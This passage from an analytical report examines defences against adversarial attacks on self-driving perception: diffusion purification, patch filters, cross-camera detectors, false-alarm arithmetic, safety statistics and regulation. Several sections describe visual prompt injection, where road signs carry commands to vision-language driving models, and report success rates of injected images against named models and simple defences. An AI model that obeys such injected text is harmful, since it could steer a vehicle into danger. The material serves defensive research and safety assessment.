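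Kassis and colleagues also changed what counted as a successful attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing a randomised defence once per image underestimates the risk from an attacker who can try again. When an attack had to mislead the classifier on only one of several purified copies of an image, accuracy fell below 17.2 per cent. Taking a majority vote over the copies restored some protection, but smooth patterns that change neighbouring pixels together survived the purification and reduced accuracy to about zero, even with voting.

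A camera captures many frames, so the attacker gets these repeated attempts automatically. As with cars that remember signs, this mainly helps appearing attacks, which may need to get through purification only briefly.

The attackers in these experiments could change every pixel and calculate gradients through the whole defence, which someone who puts up a poster beside a road usually can't. Purification may still stop attacks by less informed outsiders. But a developer can't rely on a high published accuracy without knowing how the test worked, and proper tests take a lot of computing power. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a successful attack on one diffusion-based defence took two days on two powerful graphics cards. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* notes that no published adaptive attack has broken CoDefend, a purifier for models that process both images and text,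 but because the defence is recent, that may only mean that nobody has tried hard enough.

### Patches, delays and a driving test

Most of these experiments involved invisible changes to small photographs. *DisPatch* (2025) applies diffusion to visible patches, regenerating the image before an object detector analyses it. In an adaptive test, the attacker knew both the detector and the defence, and searched for patches that would keep their pattern after regeneration. The detector's average precision, which reflects both missed people and false detections, stayed above 90 per cent for one type of patch and above 84 per cent for another. These scores were high partly because the adaptive patches had become weaker. Even without the defence, the detector scored about 76 per cent against them. *DisPatch*, like DiffPure, was tested against an attack designed by its own developers, so independent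 tests could still lower the figures.

Speed is another obstacle. At 20 frames a second, the car has 50 milliseconds to finish processing each frame. According to *Beyond Crash* (2026), DiffPure needs about 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. *DBLP* (2025) describes a faster form of purification as feasible in real time, but it also takes 0.2 seconds per image, or four frames. The delay may be easier to fix than the lack of robustness. When Li and colleagues cut the denoising in the less random version of DiffPure from 100 steps to one, accuracy under attack stayed at about 41 per cent.

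*Beyond Crash* tested a simpler filter during an attack that used a patch to steer an automated car along a route the attacker had chosen. The filter looks for areas with abrupt changes in brightness, which are typical of adversarial patches, and smooths them before the driving model receives the image. It added an average of 10.7 milliseconds per frame, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 15 centimetres.

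The filter was fast enough but didn't remove the threat, even though the attack wasn't adapted to it. On the 14 test routes, each with one junction, the attacker used the same settings as without the filter. After smoothing, brightness still changed about ten times as sharply in the patch as in its surroundings. In four runs that counted as failures for the attacker, the car followed 98 to 99 per cent of the attacker's route and drifted away only near the end. Counting these runs as successes for the filter would overstate its protection, because the car had already taken the wrong road.

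*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) proposes scoring defences by speed, ability to handle new threats, interpretability and use of computing resources. These criteria would count against using DiffPure in a car, despite its strong early results. However, none of the four directly measures false alarms, which can make a defence unusable.

### Looking for contradictions across cameras and frames

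Another kind of defence leaves the image unchanged and looks for contradictions in the data. LiDAR pulse fingerprinting and the cross-checks between vehicles described earlier work this way. A camera system can also flag a possible error by itself if two cameras with overlapping views disagree about a parked lorry, or if the lorry vanishes between two frames 50 milliseconds apart. These comparisons miss a patch that hides the lorry from every camera throughout the approach, because the images all agree.

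Sahu and colleagues built a detector called AD² on this principle. A small network summarises each current and previous image from three cameras as 64 numbers. One module then compares the images across cameras, and another compares the current images with the previous ones. AD² labels the result as normal or as one of the three distortions in the group's closed-loop attack tests (blur, ghost objects and interference). Some earlier consistency checks need the boxes and scores from a conventional object detector, but AD² needs only the images, so it also works with end-to-end systems.

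In the test, AD² labelled all 4,450 samples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics card. CyberDet, an earlier detector, had an overall accuracy of 98.1 per cent and took 0.26 milliseconds.

The perfect score is little evidence that AD² would detect unfamiliar attacks, because it had trained on the same three distortions. The training images came from one simulated route and the test images from another. Methods that looked for unusual images without learning the distortions could detect the blur but couldn't reliably distinguish ghost objects or interference from normal scenes. Sahu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would need sound or radio signals so precise that they are hard to produce in practice. This is plausible for blur and interference, but the ghost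 objects are digital changes, which an attacker with access to the car's computer could control exactly.

The group evaluated AD² on recorded images and did not connect it to the driving system. The test therefore doesn't show whether a warning would arrive in time or prevent a crash.

### Why small error rates matter

A camera that records 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour. A detector that raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of normal frames would raise 72 an hour. If a car were attacked once in 1,000 hours of driving, there would be 72,000 false alarms for every real attack. CyberDet mislabelled 2.5 per cent of normal samples, which would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

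AD² raised no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples. Even if the samples were independent, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 0.17 per cent, or about 120 false alarms an hour. The samples were taken one second apart on a single route, so they are unlikely to be fully independent, which makes the uncertainty greater.

A car could wait for three suspicious frames in a row before reacting, which would delay its response by a tenth of a second. If false alarms occurred independently in 0.1 per cent of frames, this would reduce them to about one in 14,000 hours. But they probably come in groups, because low sun or an unusual fence that confuses the detector in one frame is likely to confuse it in the next few as well.

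The same problem affects missed attacks. If a detector misses 10 per cent of attacked frames independently, the probability that it misses ten in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if the 10 per cent average arises because one patch in ten defeats the detector in every frame, the probability is one in ten. An adaptive attacker would look for such a patch. Developers should therefore report how many whole approaches a detector misses, as well as how many frames.

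### Defences against signs that give orders

Visual prompt injection is harder to filter because malicious signs use the same words and colours as legitimate ones. Burbano and colleagues propose filters, additional training and provable defences against their CHAI signs, but tested none of them. They consider two simpler measures unsuitable for public roads. Checking the identity of everyone who gives the car an instruction wouldn't work because the car can't have a record of every road worker in advance. Removing all text from the images would also remove legitimate instructions.

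*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested simple defences on newer models, in tasks unrelated to driving. The defences were an instruction to treat the image as data, not commands, a lower image resolution, and a separate model that extracted the text first. Without a defence, the injected images succeeded in 47 per cent of cases against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and in 85 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the defences brought the success rate close to zero on all three models, even though the attacker had not adapted to them.

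Two of these measures would also cause problems in a car. A stop sign is a command in an image, so a model told to ignore such commands might drive past it. Halving the resolution would roughly halve the distance at which the car can read a sign.

Other defences target pixel changes that carry a hidden instruction. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) found that these attacks depend on a few of the pieces into which the model divides an image, and masks them. It reports good results with little extra computation. *AVERT* (2026) tries to suppress the attack without losing details such as readable text. Its combined score for security and usefulness was above 98 on all four models tested, but the attackers knew the model and not the defence. Neither method solves the problem of a clearly written sign, where the software must judge whether the words have any authority.

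Training could teach a model to make that judgement. A good evaluation would include both malicious and genuine signs and count both kinds of error. Otherwise, a model that ignores all writing would get a perfect score.

Restricting the model's output helps only if the restriction depends on the scene. A fixed list of permitted commands would block an instruction to switch off the cameras, but it would have to include "move forward", which is the command the attacker wants. A separate program could reject that command whenever LiDAR detects something within the car's stopping distance, though this would not stop a wrong turn into a clear road. Burbano and colleagues similarly conclude that the system must decide whether an instruction is appropriate in the physical situation. For a car, this would require reliable information that the sign can't influence.

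### What the car should do after an alarm

Sahu and colleagues suggest that a car could switch to a backup controller with prepared manoeuvres, such as parking safely, but they leave this to future work. Stopping immediately is a poor general rule because a car that stops in a junction or tunnel creates a new hazard, and one that brakes hard may be hit from behind.

A better response would depend on which information is still reliable. If only the camera data look suspicious, the car can slow down and rely more on LiDAR, radar and its map. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the hard-braking distance from 14 to 5 metres and adds about five seconds to every 100 metres travelled. If the alarm continues, the car can look for a safe place to stop and ask remote staff to examine the images. It should stop in its lane only when it no longer has enough reliable information to keep moving.

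If a car stops whenever its attack detector raises an alarm, an attacker could stop it by triggering the detector, without having to mislead the perception model. That is probably easier, since the pattern can be conspicuous and doesn't have to resemble any particular object. One poster at a busy corner might stop every robotaxi that runs the same software.

False alarms would also make such a car impractical even when no one is attacking it. If it stopped for ten seconds at each of 72 false alarms an hour, it would spend 12 minutes of that hour stopped.

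If many cars in a fleet raise alarms at the same corner, the company can send someone to check for a poster and tell other cars how to pass safely. But if alarms are frequent, staff may start to dismiss them, or engineers may make the detector less sensitive. An attacker could exploit this by setting off alarms with harmless patterns for several weeks before using one meant to cause a crash.

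## What reliability a generative component must show

Like any software, a generative model that drives, tests or protects a car will sometimes be wrong. Counting errors over many miles can show that ordinary errors are rare, but it can't show that attacks would fail, so a generative component also needs other kinds of evidence.

### How many miles prove a low failure rate

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of failing in every mile, independently of all other miles. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this has fallen to 5 per cent, a company whose cars have driven n miles without failing can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below p:

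(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To show a rate below one failure per 100 million miles, the cars need about 300 million miles without a failure.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies this formula to American road deaths, which ran at 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. The result is 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 mph. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough.

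These figures assume no failures. After one failure the requirement rises to about 4.7/p, and after two to 6.3/p. Measuring a rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, and record about 96 deaths, to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of this kind from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula.

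Waymo has since reported more than 200 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash over that distance, it would show only that the death rate was below 1.5 per 100 million miles, a limit above the human average that RAND used. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever the software changes, and a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day needs nearly two years to cover 300 million miles. Carrying over the old miles seems reasonable after a map correction, but less so after retraining a generative model, because its behaviour may change in scenes unrelated to the update.

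### How an attacker breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that future miles resemble past ones. An attacker puts the hard case in the car's way, whereas a test fleet meets hard cases by chance. The overall failure rate per approach to a junction is:

failure rate = q × s + (1 − q) × r

Here q is the share of approaches at which somebody has placed an attack, s is the share of those approaches at which the attack succeeds, and r is the rate of ordinary failures. If nobody attacked the cars during testing, q was zero and the test measured only r. Suppose 300 million approaches without a failure have shown that r is below one in 100 million. If attackers later target one approach in a million and succeed half the time, they cause one failure in every two million approaches, which is 50 times the limit the company thought it had proved.

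*Cyber resilience of connected and autonomous transportation systems (Phase I)* (Noruzoliaee and Nazari, 2025) makes the same point about risk models in general. Past frequencies help to predict natural hazards, which follow fairly stable patterns, but are less useful for predicting attacks because attackers adapt.

An attack also concentrates failures in one place, where a fleet's average error rate can hide them. Suppose 1 per cent of the 10,000 automated cars that pass an attacked sign each day misread it. If the fleet reads ten million signs a day and makes no other errors, those 100 misreadings produce an average error rate of only 0.001 per cent, even though one junction is dangerous.

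The cars' errors are also correlated if they share a model. If the errors were independent, one would occur about every 14 minutes, and two successive cars would both misread the sign in only one pair out of 10,000. But if the model misreads the sign only in low sun, all 100 errors could fall within the same quarter of an hour, when nearly every car would misread it. The advantage of a shared model is that the company can repair every car with a single update once it has found the cause.

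Nobody can measure q in advance, so a company has to show that s is small. By the 3/p rule, 300 staged approaches without a successful attack would show a success rate below 1 per cent. But that rate applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker will look for a design that works. The result is hard to interpret unless the company also states what its testers knew about the car and how long they searched. A mathematical guarantee would avoid this problem, but Noruzoliaee and Nazari list certified guarantees for safety-critical uses among the research gaps.

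### Requirements for a model that drives

A driving model must respond within a fixed time. At 30 mph a car travels 13.4 metres a second, so if the model outputs a decision twice a second, the car travels 6.7 metres between decisions. If a pedestrian steps out just after the camera records an image, the next image comes half a second later. If the model then takes half a second to respond, the car has travelled 13.4 metres before it starts to brake, and it needs about 13 metres more to stop under hard braking.

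The longest acceptable delay depends on how far away an obstacle may appear:

t = (D − v² / 2a) / v

To stop before hitting an obstacle, a vehicle must begin decelerating within t = D/v − v/(2a), where D is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the deceleration. With an obstacle 20 metres ahead, a speed of 30 mph and hard braking of 7 m/s², t is about 0.53 seconds. That time has to cover the delays from the sensors, the model and the brakes, so a model that takes half a second per decision would use nearly all of it.

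The limit has to apply to the slowest answers, because an average can hide them. If one decision in 1,000 takes two seconds, a model that decides twice a second produces about seven such delays an hour, and the car travels 27 metres during each. An attacker may be able to cause these delays, since corrupted instructions lengthened Alpamayo's explanations and its response time. The car therefore needs a deadline after which it discards the model's answer and follows a plan that another component has already checked.

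Its output should also be repeatable. Many generative models use random numbers, so the same scene can lead to different trajectories. If a model produces a dangerous one in 1 per cent of runs, a single test run has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. The tester would need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Fixing the random numbers makes a failure easier to reproduce and investigate, but it doesn't make the model safer, because an attack that works once will then work every time in the same scene.

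Text in the scene must not act as a command, but the car still has to respond to real signs. One possible rule is that text may make the car more cautious but may not remove a restriction that comes from another source. A handwritten notice could then make the car slow down or choose another legal route, but couldn't make it run a red light or drive towards a pedestrian. The rule would also block some legitimate instructions, because roadworks sometimes require a car to do something normally forbidden, such as crossing a solid line. Remote staff could confirm these instructions. The rule wouldn't prevent an attacker from using a false sign to stop the car.

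Finally, the car needs an independent check that can overrule the model. How much it helps depends on how often both fail together:

P(both fail) = P(driver fails) × P(check fails, given that the driver has failed)

If the driving model and the check on it each fail once in 1,000 cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if they use the same camera, and the check also fails in half the cases where the driving model does, both fail together once in 2,000. A second model that reads the same image may therefore add little protection. A LiDAR-based collision check, like the one suggested in the previous section, is less likely to fail at the same time as the driving model. It must also be able to apply the brakes, because a robotaxi may have no one aboard to act on a warning.

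### Requirements for test generators and defences

A test generator doesn't control the car, but it can lead engineers to approve a car that is unsafe. Developers can use generated scenes to estimate a failure rate by combining two numbers for each kind of scene:

failures per mile = scenes per mile × failures per scene

If a situation occurs once in a million miles and the car fails in 2 per cent of the generated versions, that situation contributes two failures per 100 million miles. Road data can supply how often the situation occurs, but the failure rate is reliable only if the car fails as often in generated scenes as in real ones. Song and colleagues note in their survey of generative AI for testing that the EU's rules for approving automated vehicles require manufacturers to validate their simulation tools.

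For attacks, nobody can supply the first number, so a generator can help only with the second. It needs separate validation because it may blur adversarial patterns. If an altered sign misled a car on 60 of 100 test-track approaches but on only 5 of 100 generated copies, the generator would be unsuitable for testing that attack, even if its rain and traffic looked realistic. Developers should repeat the comparison after changing the generator or the car's cameras.

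A defence needs the adaptive tests described in the previous section, with results counted over the vehicle's whole approach in each test. A defence that redraws the camera image could also remove something real. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it erases fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000, testers would need to run it on images of about 300,000 pedestrians and find that it erased none. The time spent redrawing the image also counts towards the driver's deadline.

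### Rules on attacks and rules on errors

Regulators and standards bodies mostly deal with attackers and ordinary errors in separate documents. None of the rules in the table sets a maximum success rate for attacks on perception.

| Rule or standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 | Attacks on perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle cybersecurity | In force | Lists false messages, but not altered signs or patches |
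| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering | Voluntary, published in 2021 | Left to the manufacturer's risk analysis |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness of high-risk AI | Law, but not directly applicable to vehicles | Covers adversarial inputs by name |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault | Voluntary, published in 2022 | Excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Voluntary, published in 2024 | Mainly concerns errors |
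| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Voluntary, third edition 2023 | Treats security as one part of the safety case |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Approval of automated driving systems | Pending until at least 30 January 2027 | Requires cybersecurity in general terms |

The binding cybersecurity rule is *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). It requires manufacturers to assess and reduce risks to their vehicles under a management system that an authority has approved. Its list of threats includes false V2X and satellite positioning messages. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, an amendment in force since January 2024 improved the explanations and examples for such spoofing threats. A poster that misleads a camera involves no false message or computer intrusion, so whether the rule covers it in practice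 depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment and on how the approval authority interprets the rule.

Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434. Engineers who follow that standard rate the damage an attack could do and how feasible it is. They can judge feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. An attack with a printed sign needs little equipment and only access to a public road, though designing the sign may take expertise. Engineers should therefore rate it as much more feasible than an attack that requires opening the car. These ratings produce a risk category but set no limit on how often the attack may succeed.

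Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the only rule in the table that explicitly addresses adversarial inputs. It requires high-risk AI systems to include measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err and poisoned training data. The article also requires developers to state their systems' accuracy, but sets no minimum. The Act exempts products under EU vehicle approval law from most of its provisions, but the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

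ISO 21448 covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing has broken, such as a car that misses a sign behind a branch. Song and colleagues describe its aim as testing all relevant scenarios, especially critical ones. The standard leaves cybersecurity threats to other documents, so a sticker designed to mislead the car arguably falls outside it, even if the sticker looks the same on camera as accidental damage to a sign. Two engineering teams could each assume that the other is responsible for such a sign.

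ISO/PAS 8800 extends safety engineering to errors and inadequate performance in AI. UL 4600 calls for developers to provide a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Neither sets a general pass mark for a driving model, so an assessor has to judge whether the evidence supports the developer's claims.

### The new UN rules for automated driving

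UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June. The binding version isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the draft becomes a regulation unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. Governments can accept the text without applying it from the start.

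The UN rules on automated driving systems apply from SAE level 3 upwards, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. They therefore don't cover driver assistance like that in the Teslas that researchers misled. Manufacturers must show in a safety case that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, then monitor it in service and report significant safety events. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the global text sets no single performance limit. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said in March that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

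The comparison with a careful driver could still matter for attacks. A careful driver wouldn't drive at a pedestrian because of a sign reading "proceed", and invisible laser pulses wouldn't hide the pedestrian from a human. A system that failed in either case would be less safe there than a careful driver. A lane line projected onto a dark road might fool a person too, so the standard would be less demanding in that case. The rule leaves open whether a manufacturer may offset a weakness to attacks with fewer ordinary crashes. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison, without favouring any one approach.

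The authorities will also check whether a manufacturer's tests cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After so many published experiments, a company would find it hard to argue that an altered sign was unforeseeable. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation (FIA), describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

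Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, an older EU rule on the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/p rule, a company would need 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 mph, to show that its vehicles meet this limit. The limit covers overall safety and doesn't measure how a car responds to an attack.

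### American and Chinese rules, and what companies must report

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. It can use the global version of the UN text as a non-binding template. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked for comments on whether the requirements are feasible, whether they conflict with US standards and how they would affect innovation, but did not ask specifically about attacks on perception. NHTSA has also examined how 81 existing vehicle standards apply to new designs, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*.

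American companies have a reporting duty that covers both automated driving and level 2 driver assistance. In March, NHTSA (2026) asked for a three-year extension of its approval to collect these reports, with simpler requirements focused on safety-critical information. In a later notice, it asked instead for the "reinstatement" of a previously approved collection, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. Simpler reports may leave out unusual details that could point to an attack.

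The UN guidance on reporting has a related gap. One of its categories covers compromised control units, the car's onboard computers. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would widen that category to cover any case where a company identifies a cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant unit. It would also delete a category for manipulation of the control channel. A misleading sign leaves every computer working as designed, so a manufacturer could argue that it doesn't have to report the sign as a cyber incident. If the car crashed, the duty to report safety events might apply instead.

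A mandatory Chinese cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It covers external connections, communications, software updates and data, so it mainly addresses tampering with the vehicle's electronics. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative at the UN talks said in January that a national rule for automated driving would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions. The record of her remarks contains nothing about attacks on perception or numerical limits.

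### Whether the model should drive or only advise

Developers who want generative models to drive directly argue that fixed categories and handwritten rules can't cover everything on the road. A conventional planner may receive only the label "unknown object" where a larger model would recognise a mattress about to slide off a trailer. NVIDIA objects to separating perception from planning because this kind of information is lost between them. Wayve's system doesn't need a high-definition map, so a company could introduce it in a new city with less preparation.

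In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) told Congress that waiting for nearly perfect cars would prolong the harm human drivers cause. She considered it sensible to allow automated vehicles once people judge them safer than the average driver. By the same reasoning, a generative driver that prevents many ordinary crashes could be worth having even if attackers occasionally mislead it.

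Suppose that, without attacks, a conventional system has ten serious crashes per 100 million miles and a generative one has eight. The generative system remains safer as long as attacks cause fewer than two additional crashes over that distance. The sign in the earlier example causes 100 misreadings a day. If one in 50 led to a serious crash, the sign would cause two crashes in a day, which would cancel a month's benefit for a fleet that drives 100 million miles a month. Attacks may also cause crashes in the conventional system, so the comparison should include only the additional crashes they cause in the generative one.

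Critics of direct control point to delay, unpredictable output and failures that are hard to explain. Waymo itself raises some of these objections. The experiments described earlier support the critics, since some vision-language models answered confidently without a picture and others gave explanations that barely affected the path. Most of those models were not finished products, however, so the results are a better guide to what developers must test than to how current commercial systems would behave.

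A model that only advises the planner can take longer to respond. If it takes two seconds to suggest a different route, the passengers may arrive later, but the car can still brake in the meantime. However, the model's influence depends on what the planner does with its advice. If a sign misleads the model on 80 per cent of approaches and the planner rejects 99 per cent of the bad suggestions, the car makes the wrong manoeuvre on 0.8 per cent of approaches. If the planner accepts them all, the model is effectively driving the car, and the figure rises to 80 per cent.

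Supporters of direct control reply that a strict check can block the manoeuvres that make the model useful, such as crossing a solid line to pass a burning vehicle. The check could instead focus on physical limits, such as whether the path is clear and the car can stop in time, and leave exceptions to traffic rules to the model or remote staff. The model would still generate trajectories, but the check could reject physically unsafe ones. On present evidence, this seems better than unrestricted control, but it would still allow a wrong turn onto an empty road.
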